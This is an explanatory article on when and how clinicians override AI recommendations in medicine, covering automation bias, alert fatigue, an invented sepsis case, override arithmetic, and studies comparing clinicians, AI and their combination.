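# Human override of AI recommendations in medicine: interface design, workflow and institutional culture

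## What overriding a clinical AI recommendation involves

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Some of it uses fixed rules, for example to show a warning when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly, and some uses AI models trained on the records or scans of earlier patients. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, notes that the term is sometimes used more broadly to include reference texts and documentation templates.

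An override is a clinician's decision to act against an AI recommendation or not to act on it. Hospitals and manufacturers usually say that the clinician makes the final decision. Whether clinicians override recommendations when they should depends on what the screen shows, how much work an override takes and what happens afterwards to clinicians who override.

In this invented case, a junior doctor, Dr Hale, is covering four wards at three in the morning. A 71-year-old man who came in breathless now has very low blood pressure, a fast pulse and a raised blood lactate, which often means tissues are short of oxygen. The hospital's AI model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and rates his risk as high. A banner opens over his chart with a set of orders already ticked: blood cultures, antibiotics and two litres of intravenous fluid, given quickly.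 But his heart is failing and he has no infection, and two litres of fluid could flood his lungs.

### The five steps

To withhold the fluid from the patient, Dr Hale has to notice the AI's recommendation, form her own view, judge the advice wrong, act against it, and answer for that afterwards. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other four go well.

A clinician may not read a sepsis alert because it is the eleventh since midnight and the other ten were for patients who turned out to be fine. If she closes it unread, the hospital's log records an override even though she never assessed the recommendation. This would spare a patient without sepsis the recommended fluid, but it would also deny antibiotics to a patient who had sepsis.

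To form a view, the doctor needs information from somewhere other than the banner. At the bedside she finds swollen ankles, bulging neck veins, crackles at the base of both lungs and no fever. A doctor who hadn't seen the banner would think this looks like heart failure, but one who arrived with "high sepsis risk" in mind could mistake the crackles for a sign of pneumonia. Some designers try to protect this step with cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they can see or accept advice, for example by requiring them to record their own answer first.

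Now she has two assessments of the same patient, and to override the model she must decide that hers is better. Knowing how often the model is right would help, but she probably doesn't know. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) describes a sepsis model from the health-records company Epic that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't see a pattern like that at the bedside.

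Automation bias means following automated advice despite contrary evidence, or missing something because the system did not flag it. A doctor shows this bias when she trusts the model over what she has just seen and heard. She can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because she is attached to a wrong diagnosis. The useful skill is selective override, which means overriding wrong recommendations while accepting right ones.

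Suppose she gets this far and is fairly sure the fluid is a bad idea. She still wants the blood cultures, to be safe, and they are in the same set of orders. The default action, meaning what happens if she changes nothing, is that everything ticked goes through. To leave out the fluid, she has to untick it, choose a reason from a menu that doesn't include heart failure, and enter her password. Friction is the extra steps, time or justification that one choice requires compared with another, and it can lead a tired doctor to sign for the fluid even when she knows it is a bad idea. Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025), in *SimClinician*, distinguish soft stops, which ask for one more click or a brief justification, from hard stops, which are so rigid that clinicians often find unsafe ways around them.

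The last step comes at eight o'clock, when the consultant asks the clinician why she ignored a sepsis alert. A monthly report will also list the patient among those who did not get the full treatment on time. Alternatively, nobody asks, and the reason she typed goes into a database that no one opens. A failure at this step does not harm the current patient, but it makes leaving the box ticked seem sensible the next time a banner opens.

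Hospital records usually capture only the fourth step, the click, which can mean several things. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%). In about seven out of eight of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient, which is more a postponement than a disagreement. Cenacchi and colleagues treat deferring as a separate response from accepting and overriding. A 2026 review, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, also warns against reading an override as a sign of inattention or unsafe care, since it may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision.

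### Interface, workflow, rules and culture

People who ask whether "the system" lets doctors disagree tend to treat four things as one: the interface, the workflow, institutional rules and institutional culture. The interface is what Dr Hale sees on her screen: the banner, the ticked boxes and the menu of reasons. The workflow is the sequence of work around that screen, such as whether the alert arrives before or after she examines the patient, and whether a nurse is already hanging the bag of fluid when she gets there. Institutional rules are an organisation's written policies, approval requirements, targets, staffing and disciplinary procedures. Her hospital might, for example, require a consultant to approve any departure from the sepsis orders. Institutional culture is what staff expect to happen if they question a colleague, a superior or a system, regardless of the written rules.

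Rules and culture are easy to confuse because both belong to the institution rather than the interface, but a hospital can change its rules much faster than its culture. If it abolished the approval requirement on Monday morning, Dr Hale might still ring the consultant that night, or leave the fluid ticked to avoid ringing, because she remembers how the consultant spoke to the last junior who acted alone.

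Culture can also encourage overriding. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on the US government's patient-safety website, describes a teenager in hospital who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic. This happened in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to "just ignore the alerts," advice that a redesigned warning would not have changed.

Lawmakers can write rules and require interface features, but they have much less influence over workflow and institutional culture. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most medical devices with AI in them, though Sánchez notes that the obligations apply to those devices only from August 2028. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The manufacturer may build in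 the safeguards or identify them for the user's organisation to apply. It must also enable the overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias does little to help Dr Hale, who could recite the definition and still be alone with four wards at three in the morning. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues more generally that the Act's focus on manufacturers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Sánchez adds that a hospital can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" by having someone countersign recommendations without examining them.

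### Three kinds of system

What an override consists of depends on what the software does when the clinician does nothing.

Some systems interrupt the clinician with an alert that covers the screen and requires a response, so even ignoring it takes a click. The effect of these alerts on what is prescribed varies widely. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped about 1%. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so the difficulty of getting past each alert doesn't fully explain the gap, but being able to override an alert plainly meant something different at each level.

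Other systems provide output for clinicians to consult. For example, a radiologist may read a mammogram with an AI score beside the image, then override the AI by writing a report that disagrees with the score. This may take no extra work, but it may also leave no record unless the hospital stores the score with the report.

Some software starts actions that proceed unless somebody stops them, as when an insulin pump adjusts a dose automatically. An override is then useful only if it comes in time. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists a "stop" button separately from the ability to disregard an output. Time also matters when software only gives advice. For critical, time-sensitive decisions, the FDA does not consider professionals able to independently review the basis of the software's advice, because they are unlikely to have time.

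Dr Hale's sepsis software makes recommendations in three ways. The banner interrupts her, the risk score is available if she wants to consult it, and once she opens the set of orders, the fluid will go through unless she unticks it. A hospital that reported a single override rate for the software would be combining three different acts: dismissing the banner, disregarding the score and unticking the fluid.

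### Following too readily: the mammography experiment

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in medicine concerns the consulted kind of system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, the standard classification of breast findings, which guides what happens to the patient next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the AI and controlled its suggestions. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

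| Readers' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers performed almost equally when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers did better than the others but still got more than half of those cases wrong. These readers had more than 15 years' practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either other group to follow the AI when it suggested a category that was too high.

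The experiment's numbers do not describe any current product. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment also compared readings made with correct and incorrect AI suggestions, but included no unaided readings. A radiologist's wrong rating was not necessarily the one the AI suggested, since the scale has several categories. The experiment does establish that radiologists at every level of experience are susceptible to incorrect suggestions, which was in some doubt before. Dratsch told RSNA that the effect on highly experienced readers was a surprise.

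Later experiments were closer to clinical practice. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme interpreted 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. They did worse because the AI gave no prompt. Such errors are the second half of the definition of automation bias, and they are harder to design against because there is no recommendation to override.

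The same readers coped better with false alarms. With the AI on, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had flagged, up from 21% without it, so they were evidently willing to dismiss some of its prompts. A Milan study with smaller planted errors also found less deference than Dratsch had. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists there followed recommendations that were off by one category in 36.1% of cases when they saw the advice before making their own decision. Both studies, like Dratsch's, used far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see.

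There is even evidence of the reverse tendency. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first reading, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when a mistaken first reading came from AI as when it came from a human. Doctors also defer to colleagues, and their deference to AI varies, so it makes sense to ask what raises or lowers it.

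### Dismissing too readily: alert fatigue

Interrupting alerts usually have the opposite problem. Clinicians develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread because most of them have been irrelevant. PSNet cites one hospital where monitors on 66 adult intensive-care beds produced more than two million alerts in a month, or 187 per patient per day. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them.

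That figure alone does not show that anyone did anything wrong. In PSNet's view, most such alerts are clinically inconsequential and clinicians should usually ignore them, but they may then also ignore the few that matter. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. The range is so wide that the studies probably measured different things.

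It is also unsettled whether alert fatigue comes simply from repetition. PSNet's primer says that fatigue grows with exposure to alerts. But a 2017 primary care study, also summarised by PSNet, found that overrides rose with the number of alerts per patient and were unrelated to overall workload or to seeing the same alert again. If that holds more widely, a hospital would do better to reduce the number of alerts per patient than to focus on how many a doctor has seen that week.

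Automation bias and alert fatigue can affect the same doctor at the same time, and reducing one may worsen the other. If alerts take more effort to dismiss, for example, doctors will find it harder to ignore the good ones but also to reject the bad ones. Better design may be enough to preserve the clinician's override, or the institution may have to change first. One view is that design comes first, because the order of information, the defaults and the number of clicks shape every decision. Another is that the institution comes first, because no interface will make doctors disagree with the AI if they expect to suffer for it. A third is that neither always comes first, and that a hospital should begin with whichever of the five steps is failing there.

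## When an override helps the patient

Hospitals that monitor overrides usually count them, but the count alone is a poor measure of safety. Overrides may be rare because the AI is good or because nobody checks it, and they may be common because doctors are careful or because the alerts are useless.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs at a large academic health system, before and after it introduced an AI tool that flagged likely clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking; the researchers could not tell which. They also measured how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the AI's notifications. The quarter of radiologists who hovered least and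 the quarter who hovered most both disagreed with about 19% of the flags, while those in between disagreed less. The same override rate may therefore reflect ignoring the tool in one group and scrutinising it in the other.

### The accuracy condition

To know whether overrides help, a hospital needs four numbers. Let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its wrong recommendations that clinicians override, c the chance that what they do instead is right, and f the share of its right recommendations that they override. If overriding a right recommendation always produces an error, then overriding raises accuracy only when

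r × c × (1 − a) > f × a

The left side is the share of all recommendations where clinicians correct an error, and the right side is the share where they introduce one.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations and 90% of them are right. Clinicians override 40 of the 100 wrong ones (r = 40%), and what they do instead is right in 32 of those cases (c = 80%). If they also override 5% of the 900 right recommendations, they create 45 errors, so overriding lowers overall accuracy. If they override only 2% of the right ones, they create 18 errors, and overriding raises accuracy. If the AI's accuracy then rises to 97% and clinicians still override 2% of right recommendations, with r and c unchanged, they correct about 10 of the AI's 30 errors but create about 19 new ones, so overriding lowers accuracy again.

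| AI accuracy (a) | Right advice overridden (f) | Errors rescued | Errors created | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 32 | 45 | 88.7% |
| 90% | 2% | 32 | 18 | 91.4% |
| 97% | 2% | about 10 | about 19 | 96.0% |

Rearranging the condition gives (r × c) ÷ f > a ÷ (1 − a). Clinicians have to be more likely to fix a wrong recommendation than to discard a right one, by a factor of more than the AI's odds of being right. Those odds are 9 for an AI with 90% accuracy, about 32 at 97% and 99 at 99%. The more careful clinicians in the example reach a factor of 16, which is enough at 90% accuracy but only about half of what is needed at 97%. Clinicians therefore have to be more selective as the AI improves, and doctors who don't change how they practice can go from helping patients to harming them when the manufacturer releases a better model.

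The number of overrides doesn't show whether they helped patients. The clinicians who overrode 40 wrong recommendations and 45 right ones made 85 overrides. A team better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones might also make 85, overriding 67 wrong ones and 18 right ones. By the same arithmetic, that team would correct about 54 errors and create 18.

The condition treats every error alike, so it tests accuracy rather than benefit to the patient. Withholding two litres of fluid from Dr Hale's patient might save his life, whereas an unnecessary blood culture would do him little harm. If the errors that clinicians correct are much more dangerous than the ones they introduce, overriding can lower accuracy and still help patients. The condition is also too strict when two treatments are equally acceptable, because swapping one for the other does no harm.

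Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result for yes-or-no questions. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the clinician, and the clinician never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. The two together beat either one alone only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the clinician disagrees with it and keeps their own answer. The researchers call the AI errors that a human catches "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl in which a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg.

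Campagner and colleagues counted how many AI errors clinicians corrected, and how many errors they made when the AI was right, in seven sets of clinical data. In four of the sets, clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, and in all four the AI had been more accurate than the unaided clinicians. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 203 of the AI's errors, about two-thirds, but went wrong 249 times when the AI was right. Endoscopists judging bowel lesions corrected a smaller share of errors (42%) but still did much better than the AI alone, partly because their AI was weaker and partly because they rejected only 5.5% of its correct answers, compared with 20% for the radiologists.

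In the four unsuccessful datasets, clinicians did worse than the AI more because they kept their own wrong answers than because they gave up right ones. By the researchers' own counts, the knee radiologists kept a wrong answer when the AI was right 238 times, and gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 21 times. The imbalance ran the same way in the other three datasets. This is a different problem from the "dominance trap" the researchers describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

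### The otoendoscopy study

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to test the accuracy condition on a strong AI. Thirteen clinicians, from junior residents to professors of otology, diagnosed 100 endoscope images of the ear. Three months later they diagnosed the same images with the AI's answer on the screen. The main question was whether the ear had chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. The clinicians' accuracy on this question rose from 64% to 90%, while the AI alone scored 95%.

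In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's advice in 395 of these cases and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 31.7%. Professors and senior residents were right in a little under half of their rejections, and junior residents in a sixth.

To judge whether rejecting the AI's recommendations was a mistake, the clinicians' success rate after rejection has to be compared with the AI's in the same cases. The published counts imply that the AI was right in at least 64 of the 104 cases where its recommendation was rejected, about twice as many as the clinicians. Over all 1,300 assessments, the clinicians corrected between 33 and 38 of the AI's 65 errors and introduced about 100 of their own. They were six or seven times as likely to fix a wrong recommendation as to discard a right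 one. With an AI that is 95% accurate, they would have to be 19 times as likely just to correct as many errors as they introduced.

In 33 cases, about a third of the errors clinicians introduced by overriding the AI, the clinician had first made the right diagnosis, saw three months later that the AI agreed with it, and still chose a wrong one. Yi and colleagues attribute these errors to ordinary inconsistency between readings.

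The study has limits that mostly favour the AI. Two otologists labelled all the training and test images, and the researchers dropped any on which the two disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. All the images came from one hospital, and the test set contained no entirely normal ears. Every clinician read without AI first, so some of the improvement may come from learning over the three months. The clinicians typically spent three seconds on each still image, with no patient to question or examine. The study is therefore good evidence about rejecting AI advice when the doctor has no information beyond what the AI was given, but weak evidence about other overrides.

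### Overridden drug alerts

Researchers have used patients' charts to judge whether overrides of drug alerts were appropriate, given guidelines and the patient's history. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts. Across the studies, clinicians overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts alone, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study nearly always agreed, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alert systems and in each team's standards.

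Override rates can mislead managers about which alerts to investigate. In one intensive-care study in the review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and 87.5% of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky for older people, but only 14.3% of those overrides were appropriate.

Inappropriate overrides occasionally hurt patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked for injuries caused by the drugs, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and harmless. The review identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely when the clinician had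 wrongly overridden the alert.

Primary care looks somewhat worse. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction alerts and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart. But the researchers had chosen the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and the practices had screened out many trivial alerts.

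Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, and their accuracy can be very low. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, in a sample that concentrated on frequently overridden drugs. At that rate, clinicians could satisfy the accuracy condition by dismissing every alert unread, including the 28 relevant ones.

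### Clinicians with AI against AI alone

For more accurate systems, the natural comparison is between the AI with a clinician and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

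The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI was again 73% accurate, and together they were only 69% accurate. The researchers suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves on it.

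*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis by the same three researchers, covers only generative AI, and AI agents update it automatically. It found the same pattern across 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only a small subset of the experiments tested the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the two analyses draw on almost entirely different studies.

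Recent medical experiments mostly have not shown that clinicians working with AI outperform the AI alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, the AI alone scored 90% and clinicians working with it scored 82% to 85%, although the difference was not statistically significant. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians using language models and found that the combination did not consistently outperform the model alone.

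Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions and let them revise their answers after seeing an AI's answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, still below the roughly 87% that the AI achieved on the same questions. When the physicians were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 64.3% of cases. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer at almost the same rate, 64.6%. But the AI was right far more often than it was wrong, so by rejecting its advice they kept 61 wrong answers and only 31 right ones.

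Results are more hopeful for longer, open-ended work. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 US physicians to write management plans for cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, wrote better plans than those without AI, but they scored below several leading models working alone. They often left out good suggestions from their conversations with the AI. If they had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the AI's output in those conversations. The physicians therefore knew things the AI had missed, but they lost that advantage by ignoring too many of its suggestions.

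### The case for limiting override

If clinicians have the final say for the patient's sake, there should be evidence that this helps patients. A hospital would not keep prescribing a drug that made patients worse on average because its doctors valued the freedom to prescribe it. The experiments suggest that clinicians' interventions lower accuracy when the AI they supervise is more accurate than they are.

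AI is now often more accurate than physicians, sometimes by a wide margin. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with five AI systems on primary care cases. Physicians were rated poor or very poor on 20.7% of their cases, and the AI systems on 4.7% to 14%. epocrates, a medical reference service, cites an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, reached a median diagnostic score of 92% alone, while physicians using it reached 76%. As each new model improves on the last, doctors must be more selective about when they override it if overrides are to help patients, but nothing comparable is making doctors more selective.

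Even an unbiased doctor's overrides may introduce more errors than they correct. In the otoendoscopy study, clinicians abandoned about 4% of the correct diagnoses on which they and the AI had originally agreed, apparently through inconsistency alone. In the worked example, where the AI is 97% accurate and clinicians fix 32% of its errors, overrides lower overall accuracy if clinicians reject more than 1% of the AI's correct recommendations.

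Clinicians also don't seem to know when to intervene. The junior residents in the otoendoscopy study needed the AI most and were the worst at rejecting its advice. Seniority doesn't reliably solve the problem, because people with high expertise are the most reluctant to take algorithmic advice, according to epocrates.

A hospital can limit overrides without abolishing them. Once it had shown that an AI was more accurate than its own staff at a particular task, it could require a second clinician to agree to any override, or accept only overrides based on information the AI didn't have. Under the second rule, Dr Hale could still withhold the fluid by recording that the patient's heart was failing, but a hunch would not be enough.

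### The replies

One reply is that an AI's average accuracy may not apply to an unusual patient. Suppose an AI is right in 970 of 1,000 cases, but 20 of its 30 errors fall among 50 patients with rare combinations of illness. Its accuracy for those 50 is only 60%, so clinicians who fix 32% of its errors could wrongly override a fifth of its right recommendations and still fix more errors than they introduce. For the other 950 patients, clinicians who fix the same share of errors could wrongly override only about one right recommendation in 300 before doing more harm than good. This is a good argument for overriding only in unusual cases, and it depends on the doctor recognising which patients are unusual.

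It also assumes that doctors do better than AI on strange cases, which is not obvious. Medical Economics reports that an OpenAI model, o3, put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians managed 15.9% on a subset of them. Doctors' input may still help. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes research in which physicians improved AI models' diagnoses in complex cases, and *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) found gains when a human supported an AI leading the task. But an advocate of limits on overrides could welcome this input and still restrict doctors' power to overrule the AI.

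The reply about missing facts is stronger, because most of the experiments cannot test it. They give the doctor and the AI the same image or written case, which removes the main advantage a doctor has on the ward. Dr Hale has examined her patient, whereas the sepsis model may have only his blood pressure, pulse and lactate. Records can also be wrong. The reasons for overriding that Poly and colleagues collected included an out-of-date medication list, an inaccurate allergy entry and a drug that the patient had already taken safely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* addresses the last of these by using evidence of tolerance to identify false alarms. If there is time, entering the missing fact and running the AI again may be better than overriding it, but Dr Hale may not have time at three in the morning with the fluid about to run.

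Patients' wishes can justify an override however accurate the AI becomes. A patient may understand that a drug would probably lengthen their life and still refuse it because of how it makes them feel. A chart reviewer could record that the doctor overrode a correct recommendation, but the doctor has made no error, so the assumption behind f fails. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians gave a planned discussion with the patient as the reason for 179 overrides. Any limit on overrides would have to let clinicians act on what the patient says in that discussion.

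One model's failure can also affect many hospitals at once. A model used in hundreds of hospitals, as Epic's sepsis model was, misses the same kinds of patient in all of them, whereas a doctor with a blind spot harms her own patients, and colleagues with different blind spots may notice. If staff cannot override the model, they lose a way to prevent the harm and detect it early. A hospital could also get some protection by having a second company's model check the first, though both would still depend on the same incomplete record. Wu and colleagues found that teams of AI models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, apparently because their mistakes overlapped less.

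Doctors who rarely exercise their own judgement may lose it, and then nobody will be able to take over when the AI fails or goes offline. Yi and colleagues raise the possibility that habitual AI use during training will stop clinicians from developing independent diagnostic skill, but their study could not test it. If the skill does fade, each year of AI use would make the remaining overrides less reliable and so strengthen the case for limiting them. A right to override would not preserve the skill by itself, because a doctor can keep the right and never practise reaching a diagnosis alone. A hospital that wanted to protect the skill would have to set aside cases for its doctors to work through without the AI.

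## Whether the clinician or the AI judges first

A hospital could also ask its doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they practise their judgement on every case. The usual reason for this is to protect the patient, because people who see someone else's answer first tend to give one close to it.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees and to adjust too little when more evidence arrives. Dr Hale would be anchoring on the AI's answer if the banner led her to attribute her patient's crackles to pneumonia without considering other causes.

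A doctor's own first answer can also anchor her. Suppose she examines a patient before opening the chart, writes "heart failure", and then sees the banner. If the patient actually has an infection, she has to abandon a diagnosis she has already recorded. Changing the order replaces one anchor with another. Whether patients benefit depends on how often the doctor's first answer is right, how often the AI's is, and how firmly people hold on to each.

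### Four workflows

In an AI-first workflow, the software shows its answer together with the patient's data, and the clinician considers both before deciding. Dr Hale's banner works this way, as did the simulated AI in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The clinician has all the information from the start, but nobody can tell afterwards what she would have decided without the AI.

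In a clinician-first workflow, the clinician studies the case and records a provisional answer before the software shows the AI's answer. She then keeps her answer or changes it. Because the hospital has her judgement from before and after the advice, it can see what the advice changed.

In an independent workflow, the clinician and the AI each assess the patient's data without seeing the other's answer, and then somebody compares their answers. Germany's breast screening programme already does this with two radiologists, who read each mammogram separately. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. A clinician-first workflow is independent only if the AI cannot see what the clinician wrote.

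Finally, the AI can show an alert only after the clinician has finished, and only if her decision conflicts with its recommendation. Dr Hale would see no banner on arrival. If she closed the chart without ordering antibiotics for a patient the model rated as high risk, a warning would open.

### What a recorded first answer does

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the AI-first and clinician-first orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. One group saw the AI's answers with the X-rays, and the other saw them only after recording provisional answers of their own.

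The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a provisional answer when the AI contradicted it. When they disagreed with the AI about a finding, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion on it, although a third view would be especially useful then. They found the AI less helpful than the other group did. Answering first did not make them slower.

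Radiologists who recorded their own answer first were therefore less influenced by the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the AI-first group, which agreed with it more, did only marginally better because its members also followed the AI's mistakes. Anchoring was minimal for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal, so the radiologists may have looked harder for themselves when more was at stake. The researchers deliberately chose images on which experts disagreed, and anchoring could well be weaker on easy ones.

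Fogliato and colleagues point to several known reasons why people stick to an answer they have recorded. People dislike wasting effort they have spent, and they look for evidence that they were right. Earlier research also found that people who reverse a decision regret it more, even when the reversal improved the result. The same tendency may help explain why physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment, who also answered first, often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right.

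Another risk is that clinicians will judge the AI's answer by whether it matches their own. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when they matched the psychologists' own judgement. A clinician who works like this is reassured when the AI agrees with her and ignores it when it doesn't, so its advice changes her confidence but has little effect on her decisions.

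### The trial by Everett and colleagues

Everett and colleagues tested whether it matters if the physician or the AI judges first, using 70 US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, and a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing who or what had written it.

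The 27 physicians in the AI-first group gave the case to the AI at the start and wrote their answers with its help. The 43 physicians in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI was supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its conclusions with theirs and comment on the differences. The physicians then kept or revised their answers. Their original answers also served as the trial's measure of physicians' performance without AI, so the 75% and the 82% below come from the same people.

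| Who answered | Cases graded | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than physicians did without it. The three-point gap between the AI-first and physician-first groups was not significant, but the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point gap, so they could have missed a smaller real difference.

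Everett and colleagues give the AI's solo score as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract. The 87% is a mean, like the physicians' scores, and the 90% appears to be the median, which they give elsewhere as 89.5%. By the mean, the AI-first physicians scored two points below the AI, and neither group of physicians scored significantly worse than it. The gap is five points only if their mean is compared with the 90% figure.

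The order did affect what the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9% higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). The two groups did equally well at giving evidence for and against each diagnosis.

AI-first physicians took an average of 631 seconds per case and AI-second physicians 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six people in the AI-second group who had not followed the instructions raised that group's average to 723 seconds, and the gap of about a minute and a half was statistically significant. There may be time for this in an outpatient clinic, but a doctor under time pressure on a night shift would notice the delay.

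Some answers got worse after the AI's advice. In the AI-second group, scores for actionable decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). All but one of those 12 fell by a single point out of four. The trial could not measure this kind of harm in the AI-first group, because its members gave no answer before seeing the advice.

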